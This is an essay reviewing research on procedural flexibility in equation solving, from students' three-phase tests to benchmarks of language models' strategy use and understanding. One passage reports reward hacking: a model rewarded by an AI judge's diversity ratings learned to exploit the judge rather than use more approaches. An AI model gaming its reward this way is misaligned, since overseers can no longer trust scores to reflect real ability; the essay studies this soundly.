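Xu and colleagues designed a three-phase test that records all of this, and tried it on 158 Chinese seventh-graders. Star, Tuomela and colleagues then gave translations of it to 791 middle-school and high-school students in Spain, Finland and Sweden (*Exploring students’ procedural flexibility in three countries*, 2022).

1. Students have 15 minutes to solve 12 linear equations as quickly and accurately as they can.
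2. They have 20 minutes to return to the same equations and solve each in as many other ways as possible.
3. They have 5 minutes to circle the best of their own solutions to each equation.

The instructions didn't explain what "different" or "best" meant, because the researchers wanted to see how students would interpret the words.

There are three equations of each of the following types. The standard method works on all of them, but each also has a shortcut, which Star and colleagues call a "situationally appropriate" strategy.

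| Example | Standard first step | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4(x − 2) = 24 | 4x − 8 = 24 | x − 2 = 6 |
| 4(x + 6) + 3(x + 6) = 21 | 4x + 24 + 3x + 18 = 21 | 7(x + 6) = 21 |
| 8(x − 5) = 3(x − 5) + 20 | 8x − 40 = 3x − 15 + 20 | 5(x − 5) = 20 |
| (2x − 6)/2 + (6x − 18)/3 = 5 | Put both fractions over 6 | (x − 3) + (2x − 6) = 5 |

Accuracy is the number of equations a student solves correctly in the first phase. To score flexibility, coders look at the solutions from both solving phases. They can usually identify the method from its first steps. A student counts as flexible on an equation if they show that they know both the standard method and the shortcut, and circle the shortcut as best. A student who writes the shortcut but misses one of the other conditions counts as potentially flexible. A flexible student who used the shortcut in the first phase, before being asked for alternatives, also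 counts as spontaneously flexible.

Suppose a student solves 4(x − 2) = 24 by expanding the bracket, later solves it again by dividing both sides by 4 first, and circles the second solution. This student is flexible on that equation, but not spontaneously. Another student divides at once and never writes out the longer solution. Under the rules, this student counts as only potentially flexible, despite perhaps knowing the standard method well, but such cases were very rare.

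On average, students solved 5.4 of the 12 equations correctly and were flexible on 1.8. They were spontaneously flexible on only 0.5. High-school students in the advanced mathematics track did better, but there were large differences between countries. These are their average scores out of 12:

| Country | Advanced-track students | Accuracy | Flexible | Spontaneously flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
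| Finland | 103 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Sweden | 181 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Spain | 47 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Star and colleagues recruited whichever schools were convenient, so the figures don't represent the three countries as a whole. The researchers suggest that Spanish students rely on the standard method because their teachers emphasise speed and routine practice, but the study did not test this explanation.

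Across the whole sample, students were flexible or potentially flexible on an average of about 2.4 of the twelve equations. They never wrote down the shortcut for the other almost ten, which mostly explains the low flexibility scores. Poor judgement about which solution was best played a smaller part, though it mattered more in Spain, where students who had produced both methods preferred the standard one in 33% of cases, compared with 19% in Finland and 20% in Sweden.

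Lack of time may also have lowered the scores. About a third of the Finnish and Swedish students and a quarter of the Spanish students wrote no answer to any of the last three equations. Some may not have known how to begin, but Star and colleagues think many ran out of time.

### Accurate but inflexible

When Hästö and Star plotted each student's accuracy against their flexibility, the points formed a triangle, because almost all flexible students were accurate but many accurate students were inflexible. Hästö and Star took this to suggest that flexibility is "a different kind of (deeper) procedural knowledge" and not just greater skill or fluency.

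The triangle shows that accuracy isn't enough to make someone flexible, but the same shape would appear if flexibility were simply a harder test of the same skill. In the high jump, everyone who can clear two metres can also clear one and a half, while many who clear the lower height fail at the higher one, even though both jumps require the same kind of ability.

The time limit may also help keep students out of that corner. A slow student leaves equations blank, which lowers their accuracy score, and has less chance to find shortcuts in the second phase. They would score low on both measures even if they knew many strategies.

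Individual solutions don't fit the pattern as well. Garcia Coppersmith and Star had 413 students at an American high school solve two equations and three arithmetic problems, then solve them again by a different method. They left out about half of the attempts, mostly because the student had used a method worse than the standard one at least once. In the remaining first attempts, students who used the standard method were right 85% of the time, and those who used a better one 70% of the time. The difference disappeared in the second attempts. Students can evidently find a good shortcut and still make a mistake carrying it out, although few seem to do this regularly.

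The comparison between countries is better evidence that accuracy and flexibility are different things. If they were one skill, the more accurate group should also be more flexible, but the advanced Spanish students were the most accurate and the least flexible. Their opinions about which method was best don't fully explain this, because counting every equation for which they wrote the shortcut, whichever solution they circled, gives only 3.2, compared with 5.0 in Sweden and 5.2 in Finland. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since they worked fastest.

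A student can be flexible without having deeper knowledge. One whose teacher demonstrates two methods will probably write down more methods than one whose teacher demonstrates only one, without necessarily understanding either. The Chinese students whom Xu and colleagues tested had already learned both the standard method and shortcuts in class.

The choice of equations makes this problem worse, because all twelve have a shortcut that the scoring rules treat as best. A student can do well by following the rule "never expand a bracket if you can avoid it". To test judgement, the researchers would need to include equations like 3(x + 1) = 16, where the shortcut offers little advantage, and see whether students switch methods. Without such equations, a language model could also score well with two templates and a fixed preference for the shorter solution.

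### Judging a step without solving the equation

Researchers can also test judgement by showing students a step that someone else has taken. Rittle-Johnson, Star and their colleagues have used such items for years, alongside items that ask for two solutions. *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility* (Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star, 2011) describes the scoring.

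One item shows the equation 2(x + 1) + 4 = 12 and asks students to pick from four choices every step that could come next. A solver could expand the bracket, subtract 4 from both sides or divide every term by 2. A student who thinks expanding is the only option has learned a sequence of steps without learning which parts are optional.

Another item shows a student going from 5(x + 3) + 6 = 5(x + 3) + 2x directly to 6 = 2x. Students identify the step, which removes 5(x + 3) from both sides, and then rate it. They get two points for calling it a very good way to start, one for calling it acceptable but not very good, and none for saying it isn't allowed. They can earn two more points for an explanation that discusses the step's efficiency or justifies it.

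Zhang, Fine and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Flexibility for Algebra*, distinguish steps that are merely legitimate from those that are also useful. One item shows three ways to start solving x + 4 = 12: subtracting 12, 4 or x from both sides. All three are legitimate, but only subtracting 4 leaves x alone on one side. Other items ask for the best way to begin "on a timed test", so students know that speed matters. For (7x + 5)² = 64, the best first step is to take square roots instead of multiplying out the bracket. In the three-country study, students had to decide what "best" meant.

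Zhang and colleagues gave their test to 77 American students near the end of a first algebra course. The average flexibility score was 42%. Students made errors about which steps were efficient in 42% of their responses, but made errors about which steps were allowed in only 13%.

Researchers don't always count such items as flexibility. In *Beyond prior knowledge*, Shahriar, Ameen and colleagues (2025) asked 23 students whether dividing both sides by 3 would simplify 5a − 3 = 2. It would not, because the division turns 5a into 5a/3 and 2 into 2/3. The researchers scored this question as procedural skill, and measured flexibility only by asking students to solve equations in two ways. Scores for "procedural flexibility" from two studies can therefore measure rather different things.

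Items of this kind let students show good judgement about a shortcut they would not have thought of themselves. But Xu and colleagues warn that recognising a strategy is much easier than producing one, so these items can overestimate what students can do. Asking students to produce strategies can underestimate what they know, so it is safest to use both kinds of item and report the scores separately.

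### How reliable the measure is

Schneider and colleagues checked their flexibility items for internal consistency, which is the extent to which students who do well on some items also do well on the others. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is normally between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is a common minimum. They split the 20 items into two sets of ten. In a group of 228 middle-school students who had learned little algebra, alpha was 0.68 for one set and 0.71 for the other. In a second group of 304 students who had learned more, it was 0.78 and 0.82. These values are respectable for such short sets, and alpha would probably be higher for all 20 items together, because longer tests are usually more consistent.

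A consistent test may still be measuring ordinary skill at algebra. To check for this, Schneider and colleagues compared two statistical models. One assumed that a single underlying ability explained both the flexibility scores and the equation-solving scores, and the other assumed two related abilities. Among students who knew more algebra, the two-ability model fitted the data well and the one-ability model fitted poorly. Among those who knew less, the one-ability model fitted better by some measures and the two-ability model by others.

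This is more direct evidence than the triangle that flexibility differs from accuracy, at least among students with some experience. However, many of the flexibility items ask students to recognise or rate a step, while the other items ask for a solution. A student who is good at multiple-choice questions could therefore appear to have a separate ability. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one type of measure for each kind of knowledge and couldn't rule out effects like this.

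### What makes students more flexible

Students who have seen the same methods should be equally flexible if flexibility depends only on how many methods they have memorised. Rittle-Johnson and Star tested something close to this in 2007. Seventh-graders worked with a partner on solved equations. Some of the solutions used the standard method, and others used a shortcut that treated a bracket such as (x + 1) as a single quantity. One group compared two solutions to the same equation side by side, while the other studied the same solutions one at a time.

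The students who compared solutions gained more in flexibility and procedural knowledge. Both groups had seen the same methods, so comparing them must have made the difference. That fits Star's idea that flexibility includes knowing how methods differ and what each is good for, though comparing could also just have helped students remember both methods.

*It pays to compare*, a later study of how students estimate the answers to calculations, notes that the 2007 experiment didn't retest students after a delay, so the benefit may have faded. It also notes that comparing solutions in that experiment didn't improve conceptual knowledge any more than studying them separately did.

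*Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) reviewed five short classroom experiments on comparing solution methods. Comparing methods particularly helped students' flexibility, whatever their previous knowledge. It helped their conceptual and procedural knowledge mainly when they already knew something about one of the methods. A student who is new to both methods has no familiar one to compare the other with.

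In the 2007 experiment, students who compared solutions gained more flexibility than the others but no more conceptual knowledge. This seems to favour Star over Baroody and colleagues, who argued that knowledge of a procedure becomes deep through its links with concepts. But both groups may have had enough conceptual knowledge for comparison to work, so the experiment doesn't show that students can become flexible without such knowledge.

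Schneider and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They measured students' conceptual and procedural knowledge before three lessons on equations, and their flexibility afterwards. Both kinds of knowledge independently predicted flexibility. In the group that knew less algebra, the standardised coefficients were 0.42 for conceptual knowledge and 0.26 for procedural knowledge. So if two of these students were equally good at solving equations but one was a standard deviation ahead in conceptual knowledge, the statistical model would predict that student's flexibility score to be 0.42 standard deviations higher.

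This is consistent with the idea that understanding concepts helps students notice which features of an equation matter. For instance, someone who understands that (x + 1) stands for a number can treat it as a single quantity. But the study only observed who became flexible, so general ability or motivation might explain part of the link. The researchers also measured procedural knowledge only by correct answers, and Star never claimed that answering correctly was enough to make someone flexible.

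### Experts who use the long method

Someone who uses the standard method may still be flexible. Star and Newton (2009), in *The nature and development of experts' strategy flexibility for solving equations*, interviewed eight experts, including mathematicians, teachers and engineers, and had them solve problems. The experts knew several strategies and appreciated elegant solutions, but didn't consistently use the most efficient strategy. In an older study that Star and colleagues cite, mathematicians used shortcuts on only about 20% of equations, compared with 9–12% for undergraduates.

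If experts often choose the long method, a test that treats this choice as a sign of superficial knowledge will misclassify some of them. They have good reason to choose it, because this standard method works on almost any linear equation and lets a practised solver begin at once instead of looking for a shortcut that may not exist. Star and Newton found that experts also considered how familiar the problem was and what their goals were, such as speed, elegance or avoiding mistakes.

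The longer method can be the safer one. Hästö and Star report that a colleague asked 40 first-year students in Spain to differentiate log(x²). One student rewrote it as 2 log x, and the other 39 used the chain rule. Both methods give 2/x. The rewriting is neater but valid only for positive x, while the chain rule also works for negative x. Most of the 39 were probably just using a familiar rule, but a careful mathematician could have made the same choice.

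The objection is strongest against spontaneous use as a measure. Star and colleagues accept much of it. They describe spontaneous flexibility as a special and somewhat unusual outcome that they wouldn't want from every student on every problem, and they treat knowing both methods and identifying the better one as the main result. The eight experts would do well on that measure, because all eight preferred the shortcuts when interviewers asked which strategies were most appropriate.

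Jiang, Star and colleagues (2023), in *Which One Is the “Best”*, analysed the choices of students in the same three countries and similarly found that the method students used first was not strongly related to the one they later called best. Many started with the standard method but later preferred the shortcut.

The scoring rules penalise students who circle the standard method because they find it more reliable, which may be a sensible judgement for some of them. A tester can reduce this problem by stating the goal, as Zhang and colleagues do with their timed-test items, or by asking students to explain their choice. Their explanations can separate students who make fewer mistakes with the standard method from those who circle it because it is how they were taught. Testers should be equally cautious in interpreting a language model's first choice of method, because an extra line of algebra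 takes little computation.

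## Whether language models know and choose among several strategies

Researchers have also tested whether language models know several strategies, judge well between them and use the best one unprompted, but in separate experiments on different kinds of mathematics.

### Counting a model's strategies

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how many strategies a model can produce for one problem. They chose 80 problems from the AIME and two easier competitions in the same series, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. For each problem, they collected the solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics, and grouped those that depend on the same decisive step. This gave a reference list of 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem.

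In one problem, the solver has to find how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One strategy is to split the towers by the colour of the cube left out, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another is to put the leftover cube on top. Every tower of eight then corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!), which is also 1,260.

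Yang and colleagues prompted four models once to solve each problem and once to solve it using several distinct strategies. Two AI systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, matched each solution to the list of strategies. They disagreed about some aspect of 184 of the 924 solutions, and people settled those cases. People also relabelled 261 solutions on which the AI systems had agreed, and chose the same strategy as the AI systems for 85% of them.

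In these results, strategy coverage is the share of the reference list that a model produced:

| Model | Correct, one solution requested | Correct, several requested | Distinct valid strategies | Strategy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 184 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 151 | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 152 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% | 110 | 46.1% |

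GPT-5.4 and Claude were about equally accurate when they gave one solution, but GPT-5.4 covered far more of the list of strategies. As with students, accuracy is a poor guide to how many strategies a solver knows. Together, the four models covered 80.6% of the list, including 97% of the algebra strategies but only 72% of the geometry strategies. They also produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the list.

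Coverage counts only valid solutions, so mistakes lower it too. In one geometry problem, Claude found the correct area, 15√3/32, then tried to check it using the wrong points and ended with 3√3/8. The coders recognised the strategy but marked the solution invalid. Claude may therefore know more strategies than it received credit for. Yang and colleagues also left most settings at each provider's defaults and did not fully match the models' token budgets, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

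A single response also understates what a model can produce. Yang and colleagues ran the test twice more on 20 of the problems, which have 55 reference strategies. Over the three runs, DeepSeek's coverage rose from 51% to 69%, GPT-5.4's from 51% to 64%, Claude's from 45% to 55% and Gemini's from 64% to 71%. The researchers emphasise that the second rerun usually added less than the first. But DeepSeek's first run produced only about three quarters of the reference strategies it found across all three.

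### One model against a community

Yang and colleagues conclude that every model falls short of the human reference set. But that set pools solutions from many people, and someone who posted one solution may not have known the others. The researchers did not ask individual experts to list as many strategies as they could, so the results don't show that Gemini knows fewer strategies than a strong human competitor.

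Together, the four models produced 225 strategies, slightly more than the 217 on the community's list. Of the 225, 175 were on the list and 50 were not. The list has only one strategy for 13 of the 80 problems, and the models found at least one more for 8 of those 13.

These additional strategies are not necessarily original. In one problem, someone starts at 0 and tosses a coin eight times, moving up one for heads and down one for tails. The task is to find the probability of reaching 4 at some point. Gemini used the reflection principle, a standard probability technique. Swapping heads and tails after a sequence first reaches 4 pairs each sequence that reaches 4 but ends lower with one that ends higher. There are 9 sequences that end above 4, so 9 others reach 4 and end below it. Another 28 end at 4, so 2 × 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 sequences reach it. Nobody had posted this solution, but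 a model could easily have learned the technique from a textbook.

Contamination is a more serious difficulty. The problems and the community's solutions are public, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so a model may have trained on the pages they used to build the list. It could then achieve high coverage by remembering several solutions to a problem, just as it can get a correct answer by remembering one.

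A tester could reduce this risk by changing the problem and asking for strategies again. Suppose the child builds a tower of seven and leaves two cubes out. Splitting the towers by the colours of the missing cubes still works and gives 805. Putting the missing cubes on top no longer works. Two cubes of different colours can go on in either order, so some towers correspond to two arrangements. A model that lists both strategies from memory will still get 1,260 from the second one.

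Coverage also leaves out most of what Star meant by flexibility. Yang and colleagues treat solutions that differ only in algebraic manipulation or the order of calculation as the same strategy, and they explicitly exclude the flexibility that researchers study in equation solving. By their rules, solving 4(x + 2) = 12 by expanding the bracket first would probably count as the same strategy as dividing by 4 first. They also did not ask the models which strategy was best. The models' single-solution responses include a summary of the method, which could show what each model tries first, but Yang and colleagues used these responses mainly to measure accuracy.

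### Where one strategy ends and another begins

Any count of strategies depends on how finely the coders divide them. One AIME problem reduces to finding the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². Since 8⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17, a solver can try m = 8 + 17k. Expanding the fourth power shows that 3 + 8k must be divisible by 17, so k = 6 and m = 110. The other possible starting values lead to larger answers. The reference list counts this method and the use of Hensel's lemma, a theorem that summarises the same calculation, as separate strategies. A model that gives only one loses credit for the other, although the mathematics is almost identical.

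For the cube problem, by contrast, the coders gave the same label to two solutions that look quite different. GPT-5.4 started with all 3⁸ ways to colour a tower of eight and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour. The other solution split the towers by the colour of the missing cube.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested how well people agree on whether two correct solutions use the same approach. Two annotators judged each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them, which is only moderate agreement for a question with two possible answers. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of the pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed.

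Automatic measures of differences in wording were much less reliable. A small change, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could make two versions of the same solution seem more different than two solutions that use different approaches. A tester therefore needs a judge that can follow the mathematics.

Lee and colleagues, using GPT-5.2 to judge the approaches, found that rewarding a model for correct answers can narrow the range of approaches it uses. Before this training, 16 correct solutions by Qwen2.5-3B to the same problem contained 2.3 approaches on average. Afterwards they contained 1.8, while the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15% to 28%. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the average number of approaches fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The reward seems to reinforce the approaches that already work best for a model. The experiment did not test whether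 the trained models could still produce the other approaches on request.

Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding a model according to how varied an AI judge rated its solutions. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of using more approaches. Training on a flexibility score could therefore raise the score without making the model more flexible.

### Using shortcuts and judging when they help

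*SenseMath* compares what models do by default with what they can do when a prompt encourages shortcuts. It contains 4,800 multiple-choice problems, including 98 × 34, which a solver can calculate as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,332. Each problem with a good shortcut has a matched control problem that is supposed to have none, such as 47 × 40.

The researchers tested five models, all small or fairly old, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for easy calculations and number sense without naming a shortcut. On four-digit problems with a good shortcut, the models used one in 20–39% of responses to the first prompt and 68–86% to the second. This resembles the gap between what students do first and what they can do when someone asks for another method. But the second prompt encourages shortcuts in general, so it doesn't test whether the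 models can tell where one is useful.

*SenseMath* asked the models whether they could solve a problem significantly faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every problem, including those without a shortcut. GPT-4.1-mini answered yes for 89% of the problems with a good shortcut, but correctly answered no for only 16% of the controls, which had no shortcut. The models had apparently learned that shortcuts are desirable, but not when they apply.

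Some of these wrong answers may have been reasonable, though. One control problem printed in *SenseMath* is 33 × 87, with the possible answers 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. *SenseMath* describes it as a problem where no elimination is possible. But 3 × 7 ends in 1, so the product must too, which rules out 2,973 and 3,187. The product must also be divisible by 3, which rules out 3,031. A model that reported a shortcut here would be right. The researchers filtered the problems before asking this question, which may have removed some bad controls, but a tester should check each control by hand.

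The models were better at recognising a shortcut in a finished solution. GPT-4.1-mini correctly identified whether a solution used a shortcut or ordinary computation 91% of the time. The models were much worse at inventing problems. In *SenseMath*, they had to write pairs of problems, one with a shortcut and one without, and between 2% and 24% of the pairs passed every check. Models often chose round-looking numbers that still required a long multiplication, such as 4,800 × 2,100.

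### Mental sets in models

Psychologists use water-jug problems to study mental sets. In a typical problem, someone has jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and needs exactly 20 litres. They can fill the 49-litre jug and remove 23 litres, then 3, then 3 again, or they can fill the 23-litre jug and remove 3. A person with a mental set keeps using the longer method.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* looks for the same effect in language models, using sums instead of water-jug problems. It uses six "shortcut" problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7 on both sides, and six "complex" ones, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add and then subtract. Three models from 2024 worked through the two sets in both orders. A model with a mental set should keep adding and subtracting on the shortcut problems after practising the complex ones.

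When the prompt asked for working, the models got the following numbers of problems right, out of six:

| | Shortcut problems alone | Shortcut problems after complex | Complex problems alone | Complex problems after shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest possible with the printed answer key | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

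The last row is necessary because the printed answer key is wrong for two of the shortcut problems and one of the complex problems. For instance, it gives 15 as the answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, but the correct answer is 16. If the researchers used this key for scoring, GPT-4o probably solved every problem, and its apparently lower score on the shortcut problems comes from the errors in the key.

The order of the problems did not affect the number of steps. Correct solutions took three steps when the prompt asked for working and one step when it did not. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* interprets the longer solutions as a sign of a mental set, but asking for working produces more steps anyway. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that practice with one method made the models overlook another, but it is also too small to rule this out.

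Later studies provide better evidence of rigid reasoning, although they measure it by wrong answers rather than inefficient methods. Besides their altered competition problems, Jang and colleagues wrote 80 versions of famous puzzles, each with a small change that makes the solution trivial. Qwen3-235B solved 38.0% of them in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and 64.5% with that mode off. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well in both modes, so long reasoning doesn't always lead a model back to the familiar, complicated solution.

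Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did something similar with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. A group of 100 people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions.

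The models seem to have chosen a kind of reasoning based on how the question looked. They also did worse on an altered riddle if they had memorised the original. Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by asking the models to complete the original's text. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, so no remembered solution could mislead them. The models also answered without a thinking mode, and riddles differ from mathematics problems.

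### Giving a model the students' test

No published study appears to have given language models the three-phase test that Star and colleagues used with students. *SenseMath* comes closest, because it compares unprompted with prompted strategy use and tests judgement, but it does not require several solutions to the same problem. Yang and colleagues asked for several solutions but did not ask the models to choose among them.

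Adapting the test would not be difficult. In *Measures of Strategy Flexibility in an Abbreviated Tri-Phase Test*, Ernvall-Hytönen, Hästö and colleagues (2024) gave 306 university students a version with only six linear and quadratic equations, so even a short test might be usable. A version for a model could run as follows.

1. Start a new conversation for each equation and ask the model to solve it, without mentioning other methods. Repeat this 20 times and record how often the model uses the shortcut.
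2. In another new conversation, show the model the equation and one of its own solutions, and ask for as many other methods as possible. Repeat this a few times and combine the valid methods, since one response may omit some that the model knows.
3. In a third conversation, show the standard method and the shortcut in random order, and ask which is better for a stated goal, such as avoiding mistakes when working by hand.

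The conversations have to be separate because students don't know during the first phase that they will later have to find alternative solutions. If a model is given all the instructions at once, its first solution is no longer unprompted. The same problem arises if the tester asks for alternative solutions to one equation and then presents the next in the same conversation.

If a model never produces the shortcut in the second phase, the tester can still include the shortcut in the third. The model's choice then shows whether it recognises a good method it did not find. The tester should report such cases separately.

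The equations should come in pairs such as 3(x + 1) = 15 and 3(x + 1) = 16, where dividing first is clearly convenient only for the first equation. Suppose one model divides first in 90% of its attempts at the first equation and 88% at the second, while another does so in 90% and 20%. The two models would look equally flexible on the first equation alone, but only the second model's choice depends on the numbers. A tester should therefore score the difference between the two rates in each pair, which a fixed preference for dividing first can't raise.

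Linear equations also make strategies easier to code. The first new line of a solution to 3(x + 1) = 15 is usually either 3x + 3 = 15 or x + 1 = 5, so the disagreements that arise with competition problems are unlikely.

The same equations could also test for a mental set. The tester would give the model several equations that require expanding a bracket, then an equation with a good shortcut in the same conversation. If the model uses the shortcut less often than when it gets that equation in a new conversation, solving the earlier equations has probably influenced its choice.

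### Whether a shorter method matters to a model

People look for short methods because writing and concentrating take effort, but a model can expand a bracket with almost no computation. Always using the standard method may therefore be sensible for a model, in which case its failure to use shortcuts wouldn't show that its knowledge is superficial.

*SenseMath*'s results partly support this objection. With two-digit numbers, encouraging shortcuts raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by only one point. The models also used shortcuts more often unprompted as the numbers grew, from 20–39% of responses with four digits to 37–59% with sixteen. A solver who uses shortcuts mainly when they are worthwhile would show the same pattern.

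However, as with human experts, the objection applies only to unprompted use, not to the second and third phases of the test. The choice of method can also have measurable consequences for a model.

A model's choice of strategy affects the length of its reasoning, and therefore how long a user waits and how much the answer costs. *SenseMath* identified 171 competition problems that seemed suited to shortcuts. On these, the prompt that encouraged shortcuts reduced the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 376 tokens to 340, with almost the same accuracy. Models can waste far more tokens than this. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) describes a response that solved 2 + 3 thirteen times using seven strategies, including conversion to binary and to Roman numerals. This response would score highly on a count of strategies, although the model showed poor judgement about what the problem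 needed.

A better reason to care about the choice of strategy is that it can affect accuracy. To compare 10/11 with 11/12, a solver can cross-multiply, or can notice that 10/11 is 1/11 short of 1 while 11/12 is only 1/12 short. Cross-multiplying becomes laborious with eight-digit numbers. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on eight-digit fraction comparisons rose from 32% to 84% when the prompt encouraged shortcuts.

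Shortcuts may not explain all of that gain. Averaged over all problem types and number sizes, the prompt improved GPT-4.1-mini's results by nine points on both the controls and the problems with good shortcuts. *SenseMath* limited responses to 512 tokens, so a prompt that encouraged brief working may have helped just by allowing more answers to be completed. A model that can use a calculator would also have less need for shortcuts.

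Knowing a second strategy can be useful even when it is no shorter than the first. Lee and colleagues found that generating several candidate solutions and using them to reach a final answer worked better when the candidates used different approaches. A likely reason is that solutions that share an approach tend to repeat the same mistake.

A tester can also choose problems where the standard method is laborious even for a model. In 987,654(x − 321) + 12,346(x − 321) = 2,000,000, expanding the brackets requires two long multiplications. But the two coefficients add up to 1,000,000, so x − 321 = 2 and x = 323. If the second bracket becomes (x − 322), the solver can no longer combine the brackets this way. The answer is then 323.012346, but a solver who combines them out of habit will answer 323 again.

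## Whether a model's account of a method matches how it computes

A solver can pick a good method out of habit, without knowing why it works. Asking a language model what the steps are for is one way to test whether it knows. But the model may explain a step correctly and still misuse it, and the method it describes may not be the one it used.

### Questions about the steps

The usual way to solve √(x + 7) = x + 1 is to square both sides, which gives x + 7 = x² + 2x + 1, or x² + x − 6 = 0. The candidates are 2 and −3, and the last step is to try both in the original equation. Only 2 works, because −3 makes the left side 2 and the right side −2. A tester can ask four types of question about this procedure:

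| Type | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a step | Why do you square both sides? | To remove the root and get a quadratic equation, which has a standard method |
| Condition | When is squaring both sides certain not to add false solutions? | When neither side can be negative |
| Effect of omitting a step | What happens if you skip the final check? | You report −3 as a solution |
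| Error in a flawed solution | A student squares x + 1 to get x² + 1, and ends up with 3 and −2. What went wrong? | The square of x + 1 is x² + 2x + 1 |

The first three types require planning knowledge, which means knowing the goals and conditions behind the steps. The fourth resembles items in which students judge someone else's step.

Textbooks warn about false solutions, so a model may answer all four questions from memory. The tester can make this harder by asking whether the solver still needs the final check to rule out false solutions for ∛(x + 7) = x + 1. The answer is no, because real numbers with the same cube are equal, whereas 2 and −2 have the same square. A solver who has only memorised "always check after removing a root" will probably say yes.

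There seems to be little published evidence on how well models answer the first three types of question. On flawed solutions, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared how well eight models answered questions with how well they judged answers, using GPT-5.4 as the standard for both. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. A model can therefore be good at recognising wrong answers without being able to produce right ones, although a model that calls everything wrong will also score well if most of the answers are wrong. Including some correct solutions and asking for the first line that contains a mistake would help to detect this.

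### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use concepts that they define correctly. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a misunderstanding affects everything they do with it. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly. Correct answers to a few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone set, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

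The function f(x) is 1 if a solver accepts x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and f* is the correct version of f. If a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone set, it agrees everywhere. Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, so a model's f could agree with f* on the keystone set but differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

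"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, taking a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

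When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 55% on classification and 40% on each of the other two tasks. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled this error rate because guessing gets half of the classification questions right, and they wanted guessing to count as 100% failure.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this doubling inflates the results. The post also halves the figures for writing and editing, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification figures, so both 40% rates stand. Its stronger objections are that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that no group of people did the same tasks for comparison.

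Without human scores, the experiment can't show that this kind of gap is unique to language models. But a tester doesn't need that comparison to judge whether a model's explanation predicts its performance. If models fail this often after giving a correct definition, the definition is a poor guide to how they will perform.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only a modest improvement. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about 35% of the time.

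In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. To adapt this test to mathematics, a tester could ask a model to write an equation that gains a false solution when the solver squares both sides, then ask it to solve the same equation in a new conversation. The tester can check both answers by calculation, without relying on the model's judgement of its own work.

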